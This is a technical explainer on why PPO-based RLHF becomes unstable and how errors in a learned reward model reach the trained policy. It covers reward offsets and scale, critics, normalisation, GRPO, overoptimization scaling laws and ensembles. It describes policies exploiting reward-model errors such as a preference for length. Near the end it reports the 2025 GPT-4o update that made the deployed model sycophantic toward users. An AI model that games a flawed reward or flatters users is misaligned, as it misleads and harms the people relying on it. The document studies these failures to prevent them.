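A learned reward model can make PPO unstable even when it ranks every pair of responses correctly. Part of the trouble is that its scores have an arbitrary zero point on each prompt and only a loosely fixed scale. A 9 may be the score of the worse response on one prompt, and a −9 the score of the better response on another. By contrast, a program that checks mathematical answers returns 1 or 0, and a 1 means the same thing on every problem. The rest of the trouble comes from PPO's critic, which has to learn to predict the reward model's scores.

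### An arbitrary zero for every prompt

The Bradley–Terry loss depends only on score differences between responses to the same prompt, so adding 10 to every score on one prompt and subtracting 10 from every score on another doesn't change it. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization*, call two reward models equivalent if they differ only by a constant for each prompt. Rafailov and colleagues prove that equivalent reward models also have the same best policy. This is because adding c to every score on a prompt multiplies both the numerator and Z(x) in the formula for π* by exp(c/β), and these factors cancel.

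The constant does change the individual steps of training. In its simplest form, a policy-gradient method (the family PPO belongs to) samples a response and estimates the gradient as

$$g = r(x,y)\,\nabla \log \pi(y\mid x)$$

The average of ∇ log π over all the responses the policy might give is zero, because their probabilities always sum to one. Adding a constant to the reward therefore does not change the expected gradient. It does add noise to a gradient estimated from a finite sample, because the ∇ log π terms do not fully cancel there.

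Suppose one prompt has two possible responses with scores of 9 and 11, and another has two with scores of −11 and −9. The policy picks each response half the time. Each prompt has a single parameter of its own, and raising it makes the better response more likely. The gradient of the log-probability is then +0.5 for the better response and −0.5 for the worse one.

| Response sampled | Score | Gradient from the raw score | Score minus the prompt's mean | Gradient after subtracting |
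|---|---|---|---|---|
| First prompt, better | 11 | +5.5 | +1 | +0.5 |
| First prompt, worse | 9 | −4.5 | −1 | +0.5 |
| Second prompt, better | −9 | −4.5 | +1 | +0.5 |
| Second prompt, worse | −11 | +5.5 | −1 | +0.5 |

Both methods give +0.5 on average. With raw scores, though, half of the samples push the policy the wrong way. On the first prompt every sampled response becomes more likely, and on the second every sampled response becomes less likely. The standard deviation is 5, ten times the average, so it takes about 100 samples per prompt before the noise is down to the size of the signal. After subtracting the prompt's mean, every single sample gives the right answer. (With more than two responses, some noise would remain.)

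The mean has to be the prompt's own. The average of all four scores is already zero, so subtracting that would change nothing.

### Scale and β are the same setting

If all the scores double, the objective becomes

$$2\,\mathbb{E}[r] - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}} = 2\left(\mathbb{E}[r] - \tfrac{\beta}{2} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\right)$$

which has the same best policy as the original scores with β cut in half. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, make this explicit by dividing the reward by a constant and giving the KL divergence no coefficient at all. Two reward models that rank every pair identically can therefore need different values of β, and a setting copied from somebody else's run may be far off.

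In principle, the Bradley–Terry loss sets a scale, because each gap between two rewards corresponds to a definite probability that one response is preferred. But it constrains that scale only weakly on easy pairs. When the preferred response already scores higher, a gap of 5 contributes 0.007 to the loss and a gap of 10 contributes 0.00005, so further training can widen the gaps with hardly any effect on the loss and none on the ranking. Kutalev and Markoff argue that the scale can also differ from prompt to prompt, so a gap of 1,000 on one prompt may reflect no stronger a preference than a gap of 1 on another. If so, no single β is right for the whole run.

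The usual test of a reward model, the share of response pairs it orders correctly, can't detect these problems. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023), a reward model was about as accurate after 200 steps, a fifth of the way through its data, as after a full pass, but PPO runs that started from the 200-step version still went badly.

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that if a reward model gives nearly the same score to all the responses a policy is likely to produce, the objective is almost flat around that policy and training is extremely slow. This holds even for a perfectly accurate reward model, and a less accurate one with more widely spread scores can do better. The spread also depends on the policy, so a reward model that works well for one language model can be a poor choice for another. The paper's experiments,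 on models of up to 8 billion parameters, agree with the theory. Multiplying the scores by ten would widen the spread but also cut the effective KL coefficient β to a tenth.

### The DPO paper's diagnosis

Rafailov and colleagues trace PPO's instability to a missing term. Bringing the policy as close as possible to π* is the same as maximizing

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,r(x,y) - \beta \log Z(x) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

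This is the ordinary RLHF objective with β log Z(x) subtracted. Rafailov and colleagues interpret the extra term as the soft value function of the reference policy, a kind of average of the scores its responses receive, weighted towards the high ones. With β = 1 and the two responses equally likely under the reference policy, the term is 10.43 for the first prompt above and −9.57 for the second. Subtracting it removes the offset, leaving scores of −1.43 and 0.57 on both prompts.

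Leaving out the normalization term doesn't change the best policy, but "Direct Preference Optimization" argues that the gradient can have high variance without it. A developer can estimate the term with a learned value function (the critic), which the paper says can be difficult to optimize. Some earlier work instead subtracted a baseline, the score of a human-written answer to the same prompt, which amounts to estimating the term from one sample. DPO's implicit reward is already normalized, so it needs no baseline.

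Wu and colleagues prove that adding a constant to all of a prompt's reward scores, which gives an equivalent reward model, can change PPO's policy updates but not DPO's. For a one-token response, PPO's advantage, meaning how much better the response did than predicted, is r(x, y) − V(x), where r is the reward and V is the critic's prediction. Adding 10 to every score for a prompt adds 10 to its advantages until the critic learns to predict 10 more. The two equivalent reward models therefore lead to different policy updates from the same batch, random seed and initial critic.

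Neither argument shows how large the effect is in a real run. Rafailov and colleagues support theirs with algebra and don't measure the variance. A perfect critic would remove most of the problem, because its prediction for the first prompt would start at 10, the mean score, and end at β log Z(x) = 10.43 if training reaches π*. The size of the effect in practice therefore depends largely on how far real critics' predictions are from these values.

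### How critic errors reach the policy

To turn a response's single score into an advantage for every token, PPO normally uses generalized advantage estimation (GAE):

$$\hat{A}_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} \lambda^l\, \delta_{t+l}, \qquad \delta_t = r_t + V_{t+1} - V_t$$

V_t is the critic's prediction just before token t, and r_t is the reward at that token, which is zero until the end except for the KL penalty. λ is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how far PPO relies on the critic. At λ = 1, the critic's later predictions cancel, and the advantage is the reward the response received minus V_t. At λ = 0, the advantage is the change from one prediction to the next. A higher λ makes the advantage noisier, while a lower λ passes on more of the critic's errors.

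In generalized advantage estimation, λ is usually set to 0.95. The final score then has 0.6% of its full weight 100 tokens before the end of the response, and almost none 1,000 tokens before it. Credit for those earlier tokens comes almost entirely from changes in the critic's predictions.

*Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) defends critics on the ground that a value estimate serves as a baseline, so even an imperfect one leaves the objective unchanged in expectation. This is exactly true at λ = 1, where an error in V_t, like the offsets above, only adds noise. It fails at λ = 0.95 because the advantage then also includes errors in roughly the next 20 value predictions, which depend on the token the policy chose.

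Those errors can be large at the start, because the critic is often a copy of the reward model, which was trained using only its output at the last token. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch et al., 2024), which reproduced OpenAI's early summarization work, lists a reward model's output at each token of one summary. The outputs start at −4.87 and end with −3.93, −1.83, 0.24 and 0.65. The paper reports that outputs before the end token are almost always negative for all its policies and reward models. A critic copied from this model would credit two of the last tokens with about 2 points each just because the text was nearly finished. Stopping mid-sentence could receive even more credit, because the value would jump from around −5 to whatever the fragment scored.

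Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, observed this kind of failure when they trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to reason at length about competition mathematics. A rule-based checker gave +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, and they set the KL penalty to zero, so neither a reward model's mistakes nor the reference policy could explain the result. Soon after training began, the responses became much shorter and accuracy fell. They found that earlier tokens had higher advantages, and traced this to initializing the critic from a reward model.

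Their remedy has two parts. They first train the critic on responses from a fixed policy, before the policy changes at all. Then they use λ = 1 to compute the critic's training targets, so that the final reward reaches every token, while the policy keeps a λ below 1 to limit noise. These are the accuracies on problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), with texts of up to about 8,000 tokens:

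| Method | AIME accuracy |
|---|---|
| PPO | 5.6% |
| PPO with a pretrained critic, without separate λ values | 29.4% |
| PPO with both changes | 41.9% |
| GRPO, which has no critic | 35.8% |

The table doesn't include separate λ values without critic pretraining, so it shows the combined effect more clearly than the effect of each change. Too much pretraining can also reduce accuracy. In a related test, accuracy rose from 20.6% after 50 pretraining steps to 30.1% after 100, then fell to 25.1% after 150, a decline Yuan and colleagues attribute to overfitting.

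This run used a checker for its reward, so a critic can make PPO training fail even without a learned reward. The reward model supplied only the critic's starting weights. A developer can start the critic from the policy instead, but the critic then needs a new output layer, which causes its own problems. In *S3AC* (2026), the 2,048 weights in the output layer of a 35-billion-parameter critic accounted for over 99% of the squared gradient norm during the first ten updates, so any limit on the overall gradient norm would depend almost entirely on that layer.

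The critic also has to stay accurate as the policy changes. The same paper found that pretraining the critic on responses from several policies of different strengths made it more accurate early in the run than pretraining it on responses from the initial policy alone, although the gap narrowed as training went on. *OpenRLHF* (2024), which documents an open-source training system, lists simpler precautions: freezing the policy at first while the critic learns, and afterwards giving the critic a higher learning rate than the policy.

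### Normalizing the scores

Centering is the mildest correction. Santacroce and colleagues describe the common practice of shifting the reward model's scores so that they average zero on the SFT model's responses. This removes an offset that all prompts share, but not offsets that differ between prompts, as in the example.

Running normalization subtracts a moving average of recent scores and divides by their moving standard deviation, usually with a clip on extreme values. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* includes it in its recommended version of PPO. The four scores in the example have a standard deviation of about 10, so normalization turns them into roughly 0.9 and 1.1 on the first prompt and −1.1 and −0.9 on the second. The offsets between prompts are still ten times as large as the differences between responses to the same prompt. The gap between the better and worse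 response has also shrunk from 2 to 0.2, which has the same effect on the best policy as raising β tenfold. If the moving standard deviation changes during training, the effective β changes too.

Clipping can erase the preference. With a limit of 0.3 on the normalized scores, both responses to the first prompt would score 0.3. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* tested this limit and found that it kept training stable only temporarily. Warning signs such as the KL divergence kept climbing, which suggested that the policy would eventually collapse into a few fixed patterns, as it had in plain PPO.

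Kutalev and Markoff also tried running normalization, but report that training "often diverged suddenly". They got much better results by normalizing the advantages within each batch. This preserves the balance between the reward and the KL penalty, because the advantage already includes the penalty and both shrink by the same factor. *VinePPO* (2024) also normalizes advantages, but does not normalize rewards because they are already 0 or 1.

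Advantage normalization can amplify noise late in training. When the scores stop rising, the remaining differences between responses are mostly noise. If the scores' standard deviation has fallen to 0.02, dividing by it multiplies that noise by fifty. Kutalev and Markoff write that the gradient then stays about as large as before, but its direction becomes chaotic and the model slowly deteriorates. They stop early or lower the learning rate once the model has made most of its gains.

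A larger batch can also stabilize training, without distorting the scores. Quadrupling the number of responses halves the noise in the average gradient, whatever its source. In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024), advantage normalization made PPO more stable, but large batches brought the biggest improvement, especially in programming. With a batch of 64, PPO made the model worse at introductory programming problems than it was before reinforcement learning.

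Some instability comes from sources other than the reward, such as dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training. With dropout on, the same policy gives different probabilities on two passes over the same text. PPO would then measure a change in the policy before any update, so Huang and colleagues turn dropout off.

### Comparing several responses to one prompt

The offset cancels out if the baseline comes from other responses to the same prompt. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024, does this without a critic. The policy writes several responses to a prompt, and each response's advantage is its score minus the group's average. Scores of 9 and 11 give advantages of −1 and +1, and so do scores of −11 and −9.

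Wu and colleagues derive a similar method algebraically. They start from the policy gradient with the expected reward as its baseline, and replace the expectation with the score of a second sampled response. The reward then enters only as r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂), which is the only quantity the Bradley–Terry loss can determine. In 57% of comparisons on a dialogue dataset, with a learned reward model, GPT-4 preferred the resulting policy to one trained with PPO.

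Methods that drop the critic save its memory but have to generate several responses per prompt. With eight responses per prompt, a batch of 512 responses covers only 64 prompts. These methods also give every token in a response the same advantage, so training penalizes a good step in a failed solution as much as the mistake that made it fail.

GRPO in its original form also divides by the group's standard deviation. This corrects for scales that differ between prompts, the problem Kutalev and Markoff raised, but it removes real differences in scale along with the arbitrary ones. Scores of 10.00 and 10.02 become −1 and +1, as do scores of 9 and 11. Advantage normalization has the same problem late in training, but in GRPO it can occur at any time, on any prompt where the responses are about equally good.

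It is still unclear whether a critic is worth having. In Yuan and colleagues' tests with texts of up to 16,000 tokens, PPO with their two changes scored 48.8% on AIME, compared with 38.9% for GRPO, but the two scored nearly the same on science questions and programming. Plain PPO, with a critic copied from the reward model, did far worse than GRPO. *Le Critique* (2026) found that critics with only 20 steps of pretraining beat the group average when they had useful information that the policy lacked.

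## How reward model errors reach the trained policy

A stable PPO run can still produce a bad policy if the reward model scores some responses too highly. Stability may even make the policy worse, because a run that raises scores effectively is also more likely to find those responses.

An error usually reaches the policy in stages. People label some pairs of responses wrongly, or for reasons the developer didn't intend. The reward model learns a rule that fits those labels, and the policy shifts towards responses that the rule overrates. As the policy shifts, its responses become less like the ones people labelled, so the reward model's scores become less reliable.

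The proxy reward is the score that training optimizes, and the gold reward is the score that represents what people want. Overoptimization is continuing to train after increases in the proxy reward stop raising the gold reward.

### From labels to shortcuts

Random labelling mistakes do less harm than consistent biases. If labelers click the wrong button one time in ten, the mistakes go in both directions, so with enough pairs the reward model still learns which response people tend to prefer, though with smaller gaps between the scores. A bias goes in the same direction every time, so more data of the same kind only reinforces it.

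A preference for longer answers is the standard example of a reward model error. Santacroce and colleagues built preference pairs from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites, by treating the answer with the most votes as the preferred one. Those answers were also longer on average, which led to what the researchers call "trivial reward models". A model can order many such pairs correctly by learning that longer answers are better, with little regard for their content.

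Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, describe two ways in which this shortcut can fail. Long answers may be better only because informative answers tend to be long, in which case padding an answer doesn't improve it. Or length itself may help, but only within the range that labelers saw. In both cases, the shortcut was accurate on the training pairs. They also mention that policies trained in their other experiments wrote very long answers even where people would have preferred short ones.

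But longer output doesn't prove a flaw. In Santacroce and colleagues' summarization test, PPO raised the share of the reference text's words that appeared in Hydra's summaries from 13% to 19%, and they think longer summaries may be the reason. GPT-4 also preferred, by a wide margin, the summaries produced after PPO, which may have been more complete.

A quick test for whether the reward model relies on response length is to compare its accuracy with that of a rule that always picks the longer response. If the two accuracies are close, the developer can train only on pairs whose responses are similar in length, but this discards the labels on the other pairs.

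Disagreement between labelers is harder to fix. The Bradley–Terry model, as normally used, treats all labels as if they came from one person with one set of preferences. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey from a statistical perspective, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out that labelers differ in expertise, attention and values, and that ignoring this can bias the reward. Some of the methods they review give each labeler a reliability parameter, which reduces the influence of careless labelers. Others learn separate rewards for groups or individuals. But if two groups want different things, a better statistical model can only describe the disagreement, and developers still have to decide whose preferences the policy should follow.

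### How training magnifies an error

Because the ideal policy π* reweights responses by exp(reward/β), a small scoring error can have a large effect. Suppose a flawed response makes up 1% of the reference policy's output, and the reward model overscores it by 0.5 but would otherwise score it the same as the rest. With β at 0.1, its odds grow by a factor of e⁵, or about 148, from 1:99 to 148:99. Its share of the output therefore rises from 1% to about 60%.

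| β | Factor by which the odds grow | Share of the flawed response under π* |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.7 | 2.7% |
| 0.2 | 12 | 11% |
| 0.1 | 148 | 60% |
| 0.05 | 22,000 | 99.6% |
| 0.02 | 7 × 10¹⁰ | nearly 100% |

The last row has the same β as InstructGPT's training but doesn't describe that run, whose scores may have been on a different scale.

In this example the policy loses variety but not quality, because the flawed response is as good as the others. Suppose instead that its gold reward is 0.3 lower than theirs and the reward model overscores it by 0.8. It still scores 0.5 higher than the others, so its share still rises to 60%. The average proxy reward rises by about 0.3, while the average gold reward falls by about 0.18. A developer watching the reward curve would think the run was succeeding. The KL divergence wouldn't be much of a warning either, since it reaches only 2.1 nats.

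Scoring a response too low does much less harm than scoring it too high. If the reward model scores a response 0.5 too low, and that response makes up 1% of the reference policy's output, its share falls to 0.007% in the trained policy. This is a serious loss only if no other response is as good. Reward model errors can therefore average zero over the reference policy's responses but not over the trained policy's.

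The size of this effect is easy to calculate when the errors are normally distributed and unrelated to quality. Multiplying a normal distribution by exp(error/β) shifts its mean by its variance divided by β. With a standard deviation of 0.2 and a β of 0.1, the average error under π* is 0.04/0.1 = 0.4, or two standard deviations. If true quality varies by the same amount across responses, it also rises by 0.4, so half of the gain in proxy reward comes from higher true quality.

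Gao and colleagues also derive that the real share of a gain in proxy reward is the variance of quality divided by the combined variance of quality and error. Under these assumptions, more optimization always raises the gold reward, but by less than the proxy reward suggests. Random error of this kind can't explain why a policy improves and then gets worse. That pattern requires errors that grow in the policy's favour as it moves away from the reference policy.

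The same magnification applies to accurate scores. If 60% of labelers prefer a concise answer to a detailed one, a correct reward model scores the concise answer higher by log(0.6/0.4), about 0.41. If both answers were equally likely at first, a β of 0.1 turns that difference into odds of 58 to 1, so a 60–40 split among labelers becomes a 98–2 split in the policy's answers.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) proves more generally that a policy trained on one weighting of several criteria can do worse than the original model when it is judged by another weighting with a different best response. This happens if the KL penalty is weak enough and the original model's system picks among its responses once the criteria are known. Gans also divides an imperfect reward into true quality and a spurious feature. As the KL penalty's weight, β, shrinks, the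 spurious feature can come to dominate. Training can then reduce the share of acceptable answers if the feature tracks quality less well in deployment than in the preference data.

These results are theoretical. Gans suggests using a larger β as a precaution, but this also gives up some of the real improvement. Picking among the original model's responses does not avoid reward errors either. Liu and colleagues note that sampling more responses makes it easier to find one that the reward model overrates.

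### The first measurements

Measuring overoptimization directly would take a very large number of human judgements, because people would have to assess the policy at many points during training. Gao and colleagues instead used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the gold reward, in place of human judges. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses and held out 10% for testing. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest, optimized policies against the proxies, and checked the results with the gold model.

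The gold reward first rose and then fell, while the proxy reward kept climbing. For reinforcement learning, they found that the gold reward followed

$$R = d\,(a - b\log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}$$

where R is the gain in gold reward over the starting policy. The constants a and b depend on the reward model and its training data: a sets how fast quality improves early on, and b how strongly the reward model's errors pull it back down.

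Setting the derivative, a − b log d − b, to zero gives the peak at log d = a/b − 1. With illustrative values of a = 1 and b = 0.4, log d is 1.5, so d is about 4.5 and the KL divergence is about 20 nats.

| KL divergence (nats) | d | Gain in gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 2.2 | 1.52 |
| 20 | 4.5 | 1.79 |
| 50 | 7.1 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 10.0 | 0.79 |
| 148 | 12.2 | 0.00 |
| 200 | 14.1 | −0.84 |

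The peak is fairly flat, so stopping at 10 or 40 nats instead of 20 would make the policy only slightly worse. A run that continues past 148 nats produces a policy worse than the one it started from.

Larger reward models had a smaller b and about the same a. In this example, lowering b from 0.4 to 0.35 moves the peak from 20 to 41 nats and raises the best gain from 1.79 to 2.24.

More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Larger reward models didn't pass this threshold with much less data than small ones, although Gao and colleagues warn that this contradicts some of their other internal results. Using four times as much data made a substantial difference to the gold reward, while going over the same data four times made none.

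A 6-billion-parameter policy started out better than a 1.2-billion-parameter one and so gained less from training, but gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both.

They also tested best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n responses and the reward model picks one. The gain followed d(a − b d), with different constants. They fitted this formula on values of n up to 1,000 and then used it to predict the results for 60,000, so it was tested well outside the range of the fit. Best-of-n peaked at a much lower KL divergence than reinforcement learning did, so the number of nats that is safe for one method is a poor guide to what is safe for the other.

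These experiments used GPT-3 models and one set of prompts, mostly without a KL penalty. When a penalty was tested, it acted like early stopping. The larger limitation is that the labels came from a gold model, so they contain no random mistakes and match the gold reward by definition. Real labelers can prefer answers that only look good, and an experiment without human labelers can't detect that problem.

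### What more preference data buys

Gao and colleagues could not find a clean formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed one in September 2026. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K nats, the gain in gold reward grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

For large n, the best of n draws from a normal distribution is about √(2 log n) standard deviations above the mean. A policy allowed K nats of KL divergence from the reference policy can do about as well as picking the best of e^K responses. A dataset of M comparisons covers at most 2M responses and contains no direct evidence about any others. The smaller of e^K and 2M limits the gain.

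To test the data term, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and trained proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They collected 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts and formed up to 300,000 pairs. They then used each proxy to score 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts, and recorded the highest gold reward that best-of-n reached at any n. They also reweighted the responses by exp(reward/β), which approximates π* without training a policy.

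The square root of log M fitted the results closely. It accounted for 97 to 99% of the variation (R²) when the labels always matched the gold reward, and about 95 to 96% when random noise changed a third of them. A straight line in M accounted for at most 57%. For the smallest proxy, log M fitted about as well as its square root, so the evidence for very slow growth is stronger than the evidence for this exact formula.

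If the formula is right, collecting more data of the same kind helps little. Going from 10,000 to 100,000 comparisons raises the gain by 12%. Doubling the gain from its level at 10,000 would take 10¹⁶ comparisons, because log M has to quadruple. More data also helps only if K grows with it, and a larger K needs enough data to support it.

A developer can't use the formula to choose K. In the experiments K never exceeded 8 nats, which is the logarithm of about 3,000. The gain kept growing up to 300,000 comparisons, although the formula, read literally, implies that those beyond the first 3,000 were useless. The theory is consistent with this result because it includes an unknown factor for how many of the labelled responses are relevant to a new prompt, and because its upper and lower bounds differ. It predicts the shape of the curve better than the point where one limit takes over from the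 other.

Aouad and colleagues did not use human labels or train a policy by reinforcement learning. They also assumed that the pairs are chosen in advance, without knowledge of which responses are good, so their proof sets no limit on what a developer could gain by labelling responses the policy writes during training.

### Responses unlike the training data

The reward model was trained on the SFT model's responses, but the policy's responses grow less similar to them as training continues. The most direct way to address this distribution shift is to label new responses.

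Gao and colleagues use their formula to estimate the benefit of fresh labels. Suppose the developer divides a run into k rounds and trains a new reward model on the current policy's responses before each one. If every round starts the curve afresh and covers a distance of d/k, the total gain is

$$R = d\,(a - b\log d + b\log k)$$

In the example with a = 1 and b = 0.4, four rounds would raise the gain at d = 4.5 from 1.8 to 4.3. That estimate is almost certainly too optimistic, because it assumes that a and b stay the same in every round and because each round covers only about one nat, where the formula is least reliable. The calculation still gives a reason to expect fresh labels to reduce the harm from distribution shift, but not ordinary random error, which affects a. Each round also requires more human labeling, and training pauses until the labels arrive.

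Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, try to get some of this benefit from the old labels. They observe that even unlimited data from the SFT model may not be enough. If a reward model can't represent people's preferences exactly, training finds the approximation that works best on the SFT model's responses, but a different one may work better on the current policy's responses.

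Off-policy correction retrains the reward model on the original preference pairs but gives more weight to pairs that the current policy is more likely to produce than the SFT model was. If one response in a pair has become twice as likely and the other three times as likely, the pair's weight is 6. This weighting makes the average loss over the original pairs equal, in expectation, to the loss over pairs from the current policy.

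The exact weights are impractical for long texts. If each response in a pair has become more likely by 5 nats, the pair's weight is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, and a few such pairs would outweigh all the others. Ackermann and colleagues therefore raise the weights to the power of 0.001, which turns 22,000 into 1.01. To limit large weights further, they replace the reference policy with the current policy in each new round, since the retrained reward model should be most accurate there. They also reset the critic each round.

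They tested the method as Gao and colleagues did, with an 8-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard. The table gives, for each dataset, the share of responses that this model scored higher than the reference responses. The corrected runs had three rounds.

| Task and policy | Ordinary training | With off-policy correction |
|---|---|---|
| Summarization, Pythia 1B | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| Summarization, Pythia 2.8B | 47.3% | 75.4% |
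| Summarization, Pythia 6.9B (with GRPO) | 64.9% | 79.8% |
| Summarization, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| Short chatbot answers, Pythia 1B | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| Short chatbot answers, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 66.1% | 69.5% |

The gains are large for summarization and small for chatbot answers. Only the first row averages several runs. In a separate summarization test, GPT-4.1 nano replaced the gold model as both labeler and judge, and the win rate rose from 57.0% to 70.4%.

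It's less clear that the weighting caused the improvement. In a single run with Pythia 1B, ordinary PPO scored 59.6% and the full method 71.7%. Moving the reference policy while keeping the original reward model gave 67.5%, about two thirds of the improvement. The weighting is also very mild. At a power of 0.001, even a pair that has become less likely by 100 nats keeps about 90% of its original weight. Ackermann and colleagues don't report a run that moves the reference policy and retrains the reward model with equal weights, which would show what the weighting adds.

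The correction takes fewer resources than collecting new labels. On eight A100 GPUs, it lengthened a run from 549 to 653 minutes, or by 19%. It needs no additional model in memory, because each new reward model replaces the old one. With LoRA adapters, the new reference policy is the SFT model with a saved adapter. However, the developer needs to know the probability that the original model assigned to each labelled response, which rules out preference data from unknown sources.

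### Why accuracy on held-out pairs is not enough

The usual test of a reward model, its accuracy on pairs it wasn't trained on, can miss a serious flaw. Suppose the flawed response from the earlier example is worse than all the others, and the reward model misjudges every pair that includes it but ranks all other pairs correctly. A response that makes up 1% of the output appears in about 2% of the pairs, so the reward model is 98% accurate. With a β of 0.1 and a lead of 0.5, the trained policy gives the flawed response 60% of the time.

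Rarer flaws can be just as damaging. A response that occurs once in 10,000 appears in about two of every 10,000 test pairs, and few developers would notice two errors. At a β of 0.05, the same lead in reward would raise that response's share of the policy's outputs to 69%.

Liu and colleagues explain that a reward model's held-out accuracy measures its average error on text like its training data, but the policy's quality depends on the reward model's error on the responses that policy training favours. The two errors can differ widely because policy training favours high-scoring responses even when their scores are inflated.

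An accurate reward model can also have the opposite problem of giving nearly equal scores, which Razin and colleagues showed slows training. A policy trained on such scores has little chance to exploit errors or to improve.

Testing a reward model on held-out data is still useful. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that reward models with the same held-out loss are equally robust to optimization, whether they reached that loss through larger size or more training data. Those reward models all came from one family and were trained on the same kind of responses, so the conditions were about as favourable to this finding as they could be.

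Public benchmarks compare reward models that differ widely. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is harder than its widely used predecessor, and reward models score about 20 points lower on it. Its scores predict the results of best-of-n sampling well, but they predict PPO results less reliably. A reward model built on a different base model from the policy can do poorly in PPO despite a high score. A developer choosing a reward model therefore learns more from a short training run with the intended policy, followed by human checks of the trained policy's responses, than from a leaderboard ranking, although the run and checks cost far more than a benchmark score.

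### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A widely reported failure in a deployed system began with the feedback itself. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

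In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that the update that made ChatGPT more sycophantic had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User ratings can favour agreeable answers, so the new signal probably made the model even more agreeable.

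OpenAI released the update even though some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. The offline evaluations looked good, users in a small trial seemed to like the new model, and the release checks included no specific test for sycophancy. OpenAI later said it would treat behavioural problems of this kind as grounds for blocking a release.

This account supports part of the chain from labels to policy. A biased source of feedback entered the reward, the policy moved in the direction of the bias, and tests that measured approval did not catch it. Users did approve of many of these answers, so the ratings may have accurately recorded what they liked at that moment. A more accurate model of the ratings would not have closed the gap between labels and what people want, which a gold model leaves out.

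The account doesn't establish how much the new signal contributed, because OpenAI changed several things at once and published no experiment that separated them. OpenAI also gave no KL divergence or reward curves, so outsiders can't tell whether the policy had passed a peak like the one Gao and colleagues measured.

### Ensembles of reward models

Another remedy is to train several reward models and combine their scores. If the models' errors are independent, averaging five scores cuts the error variance to a fifth. In the earlier example with normally distributed errors, the average error under π* would fall from 0.4 to 0.08.

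A more cautious approach is to lower the reward when the reward models disagree. If five models score a response 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 3.0, the average of 1.4 still rewards the policy for the one inflated score, but using the lowest score, 0.9, does not. Liu and colleagues describe a gentler version that subtracts a multiple of the uncertainty from the score. This lowers the reward for unusual responses whether they are bad or merely new, so the policy also loses some good ones.

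*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) found that combining the scores of several reward models conservatively reduced overoptimization in experiments modelled on those of Gao and colleagues. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) found that ensembles helped but did not solve the problem, because their members often made the same mistakes. Ensembles whose members were pretrained separately did better than those whose members differed only in fine-tuning. If longer answers are preferred more often in the shared training data, all the reward models can learn to favour length and give similar scores even when those scores are wrong.

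An ensemble of five frozen 7B reward models takes 70 GB of memory, compared with 14 GB for a single model. This raises the total for a PPO run with four 7B models from 280 GB to 336 GB, an increase of 20%. If the policy and critic train through adapters, the total nearly doubles, from 60 GB to 116 GB. The four extra scoring passes also add about 40% to the computation in each iteration.

Two methods save most of that memory. The reward models can share one frozen base and differ only in their adapters, but their shared pretraining makes them more likely to make the same mistakes. *WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) instead averages the weights of several reward models into one. During PPO, the averaged model takes no more memory or time than an ordinary reward model, although the developer still has to train all the originals. The developer also gets only one score per response,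 and so can't use disagreement between reward models as a warning.

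## What the reference policy prevents and where it fails

The KL penalty limits how far training can follow a reward model's mistakes, and it helps keep the policy's responses fluent and varied. But it only measures distance from the reference policy, so it penalizes a 10-nat move towards better answers as much as a 10-nat move towards a flaw that the reward model overrates. The penalty also needs a sensible β and software that estimates the KL divergence correctly.

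### The two jobs

The reference policy keeps responses close to those the reward model was trained on, where its scores are most reliable. It also preserves fluency and variety. A reward is one number for a whole response, and many responses deserve the same number. The reference policy's probabilities reflect what the model learned in pretraining and fine-tuning about which of them sound natural. In the formula for the ideal policy π*, two responses with the same reward have the same factor exp(reward/β), so a 70–30 split between them under the reference policy remains 70–30 under π*, whatever the value of β.

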